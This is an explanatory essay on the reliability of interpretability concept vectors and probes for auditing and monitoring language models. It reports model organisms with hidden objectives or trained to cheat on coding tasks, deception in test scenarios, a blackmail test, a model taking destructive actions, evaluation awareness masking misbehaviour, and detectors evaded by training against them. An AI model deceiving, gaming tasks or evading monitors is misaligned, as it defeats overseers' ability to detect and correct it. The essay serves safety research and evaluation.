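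### The Jacobian lens on misaligned models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues also tested the J-lens, which shows words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, on two model organisms. In the reward-model organism, "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the J-lens's 25 highest-scoring tokens at the start of the answer to ordinary prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a similar model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens didn't show them on these prompts or the others.

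The second model organism had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers gave it and a normal model 40 ordinary coding prompts, including a request for a program to check credit card numbers, and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the J-lens. These words were common for the misaligned model and almost absent for the normal one. The difference was clearest when the researchers made the answer begin with "I".

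However, the words were already common after the model had read documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they may partly reflect the subject of the documents instead of an intention to deceive. The documents alone wouldn't explain why further training on coding tasks made the signal stronger. A useful control would be a model that reads the same documents and then learns to program honestly.

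The researchers also knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know would have to notice "reward" and "bias" among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant". Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the J-lens for screening and warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might not appear in it.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour may leave a much more obvious trace than behaviour that emerges gradually during normal training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. In some fine-tuned models, simple methods can even reveal what the training documents were about. A method that finds such a trace might miss a tendency to deceive that developed across millions of varied tasks.

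The AuditBench results support part of this objection. The agent's success rate averaged 51.3% across tools for models taught with documents and given the milder training against confessing, and 22.2% for models taught with chats and given the stronger training. In the harder second group, no tool beat asking ordinary questions by more than 2.1 percentage points. How researchers planted the behaviour therefore mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used.

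Sheshadri and colleagues reply that researchers should test methods on models made in many ways, since nobody knows which of these models best resemble future ones. Researchers can also let more of the behaviour develop on its own. The coding organism learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, then developed other kinds of misbehaviour that its developers had never directly trained. This is only a partial answer, because its training still began with documents about cheating.

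Model organisms are useful even if their planted traits are too easy to detect. A vector that can't detect a crude version of a behaviour probably won't detect a subtle one, so failures are more informative than successes. But this assumes that the model has the planted trait. An October 2025 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that training on synthetic documents only sometimes implants genuine beliefs. If a model repeats a claim that it doesn't believe, a good belief vector should give the claim a low score, and the researcher would wrongly count this as the vector's failure.

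### Why deception is difficult to label

Even training a model to say false things doesn't provide ground truth for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to accomplish some outcome. To label an answer as strategic deception, researchers therefore need to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. The paper argues that researchers currently lack enough examples they can label confidently.

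They compare deception in AI with deception in animals. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, even when it doesn't need the toilet. It has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining works. If it changes its behaviour when the owner becomes sceptical, that is some evidence that it considers the owner's beliefs. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably responding to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything.

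Mixing reflexes with strategic deception in a test can make a detector look much better at catching strategic deception than it is. Suppose 80% of the deceptive examples are reflexes and 20% are strategic. A vector that scores every reflex above every honest answer, but does no better than chance at distinguishing strategic lies from honest answers, has an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Chatbots are usually trained to be honest, so researchers often encourage them to deceive by putting them in fictional scenarios, as Goldowsky-Dill and others did in 2025 to test linear probes for strategic deception. A model in such a scenario may be trying to deceive someone, or it may be following an instruction to play a deceptive character. A probe that detects only role-play could perform very well on these scenarios but would miss a model that deceives its developers without being asked.

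A prompt can also change what the model believes. Suppose a chatbot normally says that a chemical is dangerous, but says it is safe after reading a prompt from the manufacturer. The second answer may be a lie, or the prompt may have convinced the model. Asking the model the question beforehand, as *Telling FIBS* does, doesn't rule out the second explanation.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and expect each to help only partly:

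- **Detecting falsehoods.** Researchers can look for statements that the model believes are false and ignore its intentions. They still need to know what it believes.
- **Using written reasoning.** Models sometimes write that they plan to deceive. This works for current models but may not work for future ones.
- **Training model organisms.** Researchers know how they trained the model, but its beliefs and motives remain uncertain.
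- **Collecting natural examples.** These avoid artificial scenarios, but they can be just as hard to label.
- **Testing on simple lies.** A detector trained on simple lies might also work on complex ones, but researchers need labelled examples of complex lies to find out.

### Evidence that could support a label

Researchers can get better labels by changing the situation and checking whether the lie changes as a strategic one should. Suppose an AI agent that sells used cars reads that a car's brakes are worn and tells a buyer that they are fine. Several tests would help to explain why:

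1. Ask the agent to fill in a repair order that the buyer won't see. If it orders new brakes, it probably still believes they are worn.
2. Tell the agent that the buyer has already read the inspection report. A strategic liar should usually stop, because the lie can no longer work.
3. Remove the agent's reason to make the sale. If it still lies, selling the car probably wasn't the motive.
4. Remove any instruction to act like a pushy salesman. If the lying stops, the agent may only have been playing a role.

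The first test provides evidence about belief, and the second and third about intention. If all four results suggest strategic deception, the label is much more convincing than one based on the false statement alone. Written reasoning that mentions misleading the buyer would strengthen it further. The tests need many runs because a model's answers vary. They show how the agent tends to behave more clearly than why it gave a particular answer.

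The label must not depend on the vector under test, because the test would then partly compare the vector with itself. Researchers should also report how many cases they left out as ambiguous, because a detector that does well on the clearest lies may do much worse on the rest.

If researchers can't label individual cases, they can still test whether a readout changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, which nobody can observe directly. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards and away from the idea of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic. The NLA's descriptions mentioned testing more often when the model had more reason to suspect a test, and generally less often when the prompts were more realistic.

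This is good evidence that the readout is related to the model's suspicion, but it doesn't give an error rate. In the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written reasoning did, partly because the researchers checked only 50 tokens from each long response. A similar experiment on deception could show that a vector's score rises when a model has more reason to lie, but not how many lies the vector misses.

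## Deciding how far to rely on a concept vector

How much evidence a concept vector needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. A company that wants to say its model doesn't lie needs to know how many lies the vector misses, but a researcher who only wants ideas about what to investigate can work without knowing that.

### Four uses and the evidence they need

A concept vector needs the least evidence behind it when it is used only to suggest hypotheses. If a desperation vector scores high just before a model cheats on an impossible programming task, a researcher can make the task possible and see whether the cheating stops. A wrong hypothesis wastes only the time spent checking it, but checking many of them can take a lot of time. On AuditBench, an honesty vector led to false confessions, which made the auditing agent less successful than it was without the vector.

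A vector can also corroborate a conclusion that other evidence supports, as long as the two are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated the NLA's signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 this way, checking them with other methods.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where a vector exposed a misleading result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become better at recognizing them as tests. When a team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This was a good reason to distrust the 0%, even if the vector didn't mean exactly "this is a test". It would take more evidence to conclude that the model misbehaves 8% of the time when it doesn't suspect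 a test, because steering can also cause bad behaviour by disrupting the model.

Before using a concept vector to monitor a deployed model, a developer needs to know its error rates on the kind of conversations the monitor will process, at the threshold the developer will use, even if the vector has a good AUROC on stories.

Certifying that a model is safe is the most demanding use, because it is a claim about every situation in which people might use the model, including ones nobody has tested. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking, and that he couldn't see a realistic world in which researchers understand models well enough to give robust guarantees. None of the tests in the earlier sections could provide such a guarantee.

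### Rare behaviour and false alarms

Suppose a developer monitors 1,000,000 conversations, and the model deceives the user in 100 of them. A detector catches 95% of the deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- True alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are right: 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

A reviewer will read about 106 flagged conversations for each deceptive one, compared with about 10,000 if they read conversations at random. A flag alone therefore doesn't show that a conversation is deceptive.

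The detector in this example is very good by the usual measure, AUROC. These error rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.9975 if the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. But AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the behaviour is, so it can't reveal the problem.

Now suppose the developer runs a second detector on the flagged conversations, with the same error rates as the first but unrelated errors. It confirms about 90 of the true alarms (0.95 × 95) and 100 of the false ones (0.01 × 9,999), so about 47% of the remaining alarms are right. A third such detector would raise the figure to about 99%. But each added detector also discards some true alarms, so the developer misses about 10 of the 100 deceptive conversations with two detectors and 14 with three.

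Most of this benefit disappears if the detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the first detector's false alarms come from users writing thrillers about liars, and the second detector flags all of these too. It then confirms about 5,050 false alarms instead of 100, and less than 2% of the remaining alarms are right. Two vectors built from the same stories would probably share mistakes like this. A record of what an AI agent did is a better second check, because it can show whether the agent's report was true.

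The developer could raise the threshold instead of adding a second check. Half of the alarms would be right if the detector still caught 95 of the deceptive conversations and wrongly flagged only about one honest conversation in 10,500. To show that a detector is this accurate, researchers would need to test it on more than 30,000 honest conversations without a single false alarm, because zero false alarms on n conversations lets them be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. AxBench, by comparison, has about 72 test examples per concept.

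A monitor that checks every token also has many more chances to raise a false alarm. If a conversation has 1,000 tokens and false alarms are independent, keeping them to 1% of conversations requires a rate of about one in 100,000 tokens.

### Why a low score is weak evidence of absence

A high score is more informative than a low one. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little."

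Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to deceive. A vector detects such tendencies 95% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden tendency becomes

after a high score: (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

after a low score: (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.6%.

But suppose the 95% detection rate comes from models with planted behaviours, and there is an even chance that the vector doesn't respond at all to the kind of deception this model might have. The detection rate falls to 47.5%. A high score still raises the probability of deception to 84%, but a low score reduces it only to 5.6%. Doubts about whether the tests resemble the real case therefore make a low score much less reassuring, while barely weakening the evidence from a high one. This assumes that the false-alarm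 rate is right. If the vector also responds to something other than deception that is common in the new texts, a high score is weaker evidence too.

A vector can miss something for many reasons. The model may represent it at another layer or in a different form. For example, Claude continued a Spanish passage in Spanish even after researchers swapped its "Spanish" vector for the "French" one. A model may also behave badly without representing its behaviour as bad. This is how a probe missed the "fanatic" model, which rationalized its hostility.

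Researchers can rely more on a low score if they can show that the vector would have responded to the behaviour. They can test this by inserting known cases into the same kind of conversation and counting how many the vector detects. If it detects 60 out of 60, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of cases like those. However, the inserted cases reflect the researchers' own ideas about deception, and the model may represent deception differently.

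### Labels that suggest too much

When Sofroniew and colleagues announced their results, they stated that none of the results show whether language models feel anything. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on human emotions and driven by internal representations. Someone who sees only a chart of "desperation" over a conversation could easily mistake it for a measure of feeling.

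Even if an emotion vector has the right label, a high score also doesn't establish that the emotion is Claude's. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as mainly "local": they represent the emotion most relevant to what the model is writing or about to write, not a lasting state of Claude. When Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily follow the character's emotions. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" score first rose when the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It rose again when the model was reasoning about its own deadline.

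Words such as "aware" raise a similar problem. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. A high readout for wrongdoing would be weak evidence of this awareness by itself, because deleting files might raise the readout even when the user had allowed it. Comparing readouts for the same command with and without permission would be a better test. To show that this awareness affects the model's decisions, researchers would also have to change the representation and see whether the model acts differently.

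### From test texts to deployed models

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring for spikes in desperation or panic as an early warning of bad behaviour. They argue that emotion vectors could work better than a list of specific behaviours, because desperation can arise in many situations. But monitoring these vectors would also cause false alarms. For example, the "desperate" score rose when Claude noticed during a long coding session that it was running through its token budget. A deployed model also talks to novelists and to people in real distress, so the false-alarm rate could be much higher than in test scenarios.

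Error rates can also change when the developer updates the model. The training that turned Sonnet 4.5 into an assistant increased its scores for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and reduced those for "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". A threshold that flagged 1% of conversations before such training might flag a quite different share afterwards, so developers should measure error rates again for each version, and probably rebuild the vectors too.

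A detector built from interpretable parts isn't necessarily more robust. Nanda and colleagues found that classifiers built from a few SAE features generally didn't work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, though the team had expected them to because people can understand the features.

Training a model against a detector can change the model's activations so that the detector stops responding while the bad behaviour continues.

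### When a study takes the vector's meaning for granted

Some studies use concept vectors as tools for investigating something else, so their conclusions depend on what the vectors mean. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, investigated whether models can report on their own internal states. A model can always make up a plausible answer, so Lindsey changed the internal state and checked whether the answer changed to match:

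1. Choose 50 words at random. For each one, take the activation just before the model replies to "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtract the average activation for other words.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add a word's vector to the activations during the question and the answer.
4. Have another model judge whether the answer reports an injected thought before mentioning the word, and whether it identifies the word correctly.

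With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. When nothing was injected, none of the production models reported a thought in 100 trials. The vectors didn't increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, so they probably didn't just make the model more likely to say yes.

Researchers know whether they injected a vector, so they can test whether the model detects the injection without knowing what the vector means. Testing whether the model identifies the concept does depend on the vector's meaning, and Lindsey acknowledges that the vectors may have meanings for the model other than the intended one. If the "bread" vector mostly represents baking, a model that reports a thought about ovens may be right even though the judge marks it wrong. This makes failures hard to interpret, but successes are more convincing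 because a model would rarely name the right word by chance.

Lindsey also tried vectors without a known meaning. The model didn't report any injection of random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength, and then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors with their signs reversed worked about as well as the originals at strength 4. In both cases, the model reported detecting unrelated words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that it made them up, but this can't be checked because nobody knows what these vectors represent in the model.

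The "bread" vector may also represent a plan to say "bread" more than the idea of bread, because the researcher records the activation when the model is about to talk about bread. A model with such a plan might claim to detect a thought just to have a reason to mention bread. To test this, Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which gave it another way to bring up the word. The detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials, so this explanation is unlikely.

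In another experiment, the same ambiguity supports Lindsey's interpretation. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's own answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector to the activations from before the answer, the model more often said it had intended the word. Adding the vector only after the answer didn't have a similar effect. This suggests that the model uses a record of its earlier plans to judge whether an answer was its own, so a vector that represents a plan to say "bread" is the right kind to use in this test.

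The third kind of experiment relies on the labels most. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured whether they did so by the cosine similarity between their activations and the "aquariums" vector. The similarity was higher when models were told to think about aquariums than when they were told not to, but in both cases it was above the baseline from unrelated words. Some of this similarity may come from reading the word "aquariums" in the instruction. Lindsey thinks the model probably carries earlier words forward to later tokens fairly indiscriminately. This could explain why the similarity is above the baseline, but not why it differs between the two instructions.

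The detection result has held up well. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest in the assistant role the model was trained for. They also report that a single linear confound can't explain the detections.

It is less clear what to call this ability. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed* opens with Claude's report of "experiencing something that feels like an intrusive thought about 'betrayal'." Lindsey's experiments can verify that the model detected an injection and named the concept, but the model may have made up the rest of such a description. One reader objected online that the paper confuses introspective awareness with detecting an external signal. That objection applies more to the first experiment than to the one about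 intended answers, where the model seems to use information about its own plans without being asked to look for anything unusual.

### How laboratories use vectors

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview assesses both the model's alignment and its welfare. *Emotion Probes*, an online summary, explains that both assessments use emotion vectors made from stories, as in the Sonnet 4.5 study. *Section 5*, from the same set of summaries, lists the correlation between the model's stated preferences and its emotion readouts among the signs that its answers had become more reliable. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model learned both its preferences and its associations with emotion words from the same human writing. The two could agree even if neither reveals anything about the model's welfare.

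*White-Box Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's alignment assessment also used an automated system to flag transcripts from reinforcement learning with scores in the 99th percentile. A percentile threshold flags about the same share of transcripts however often the model misbehaves. It is a sensible way to choose which transcripts to read, but the number of flags doesn't measure how common misbehaviour is.

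Anthropic also used a tool that, like an NLA, describes activations in words and may include made-up details. Anthropic treats a concept as solidly supported if it appears consistently in the tool's descriptions at several positions. But neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so the tool can easily make the same mistake at each position.

The steering results show that conclusions about one model or behaviour may not hold for another. In Sonnet 4.5, adding the "happy" vector reduced blackmail. In Mythos Preview, adding vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while vectors for negative emotions made them less common. A developer who had concluded from the Sonnet 4.5 result that happier models are safer could have made Mythos Preview more destructive.

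By the end of 2026, Anthropic was relying more on its models' internals because their written reasoning was becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards fully understanding neural networks, but it now focuses on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes catching misbehaviour that models don't mention in their reasoning and finding the causes of incidents.

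Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Using them as a secondary safeguard is reasonable, because a monitor that misses an unknown share of cases can still catch some that other safeguards miss, as long as nobody relaxes those safeguards because of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

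### Usefulness or full understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues now judge methods by how useful they are on proxy tasks. A proxy task is good only if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to their real goal.

Their main example is their own work on SAEs. They spent much of 2024 largely trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. But nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be, or how a smaller error related to how useful SAEs were. They learned far more from practical tasks, for example that SAE-based classifiers did not generalize better.

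They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's reasoning, and developing new methods only when these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites the example of work on Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that some industries avoid AI because a few mistakes could be very harmful and nobody can fully set limits on what a model will do. Better interpretability could help set bounds on the possible errors. A high average score on a proxy task can't do this, because the task may not include the worst errors. The law also requires explanations for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, and a lender can't meet that requirement by showing that its model usually makes good decisions.

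*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric. One commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post argues that it is nearly impossible to plan the most important scientific breakthroughs around a practical benefit. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only work that would be useful within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

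For monitoring and audits, Nanda and colleagues have the better argument, because researchers can count the errors that matter and compare a vector with simpler methods. Amodei is right that safety guarantees would require bounds on errors, but no current method provides such bounds for a large language model. Until one does, a model shouldn't be certified as safe on the basis of a concept vector. The argument from Newton and Darwin is a good reason for some researchers to keep working towards full understanding, but it doesn't make today's vectors more reliable.

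### Checking a claim about a concept vector

The table is for readers who want to know what evidence to look for when assessing a claim about a concept vector. The first six rows follow the list of claims about the deception vector, and the last row covers claims that a model lacks a property.

| Claim | Test | Control | Failure to check for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector detects the concept | Score new texts from a different source | A classifier that uses only word counts, and the same method on a network with random weights | The texts differ in topic or wording as well as in the concept |
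| The direction is reproducible | Build it again from separate texts, topics and authors | Its similarity to vectors for related concepts | All the texts share a confound, which reproduces perfectly |
| Adding the vector changes behaviour | Steer in both directions at several strengths on new prompts | Random and related vectors of the same length, plus a measure of fluency | Steering disrupts the model or only makes certain words more likely |
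| The model uses the direction | Ablate it, or swap it for another concept's vector and predict the new answer | An unrelated direction along which activations vary as much | The edit activates a dormant direction, or the model has another way to get the same result |
| The vector stands for this concept and no other | Change only the concept, then change only other properties | Vectors for the most likely alternatives, such as urgency for desperation | The score also follows something that usually accompanies the concept |
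| The vector works in deployment | Label a random sample of real conversations, including low-scoring ones | A language model that reads the same conversations | The behaviour is so rare that most alarms are false |
| The model lacks the property, because the score is low | Insert known cases into the same kind of conversation | Other methods, including ordinary questions | The model represents the property in a form that the vector misses |
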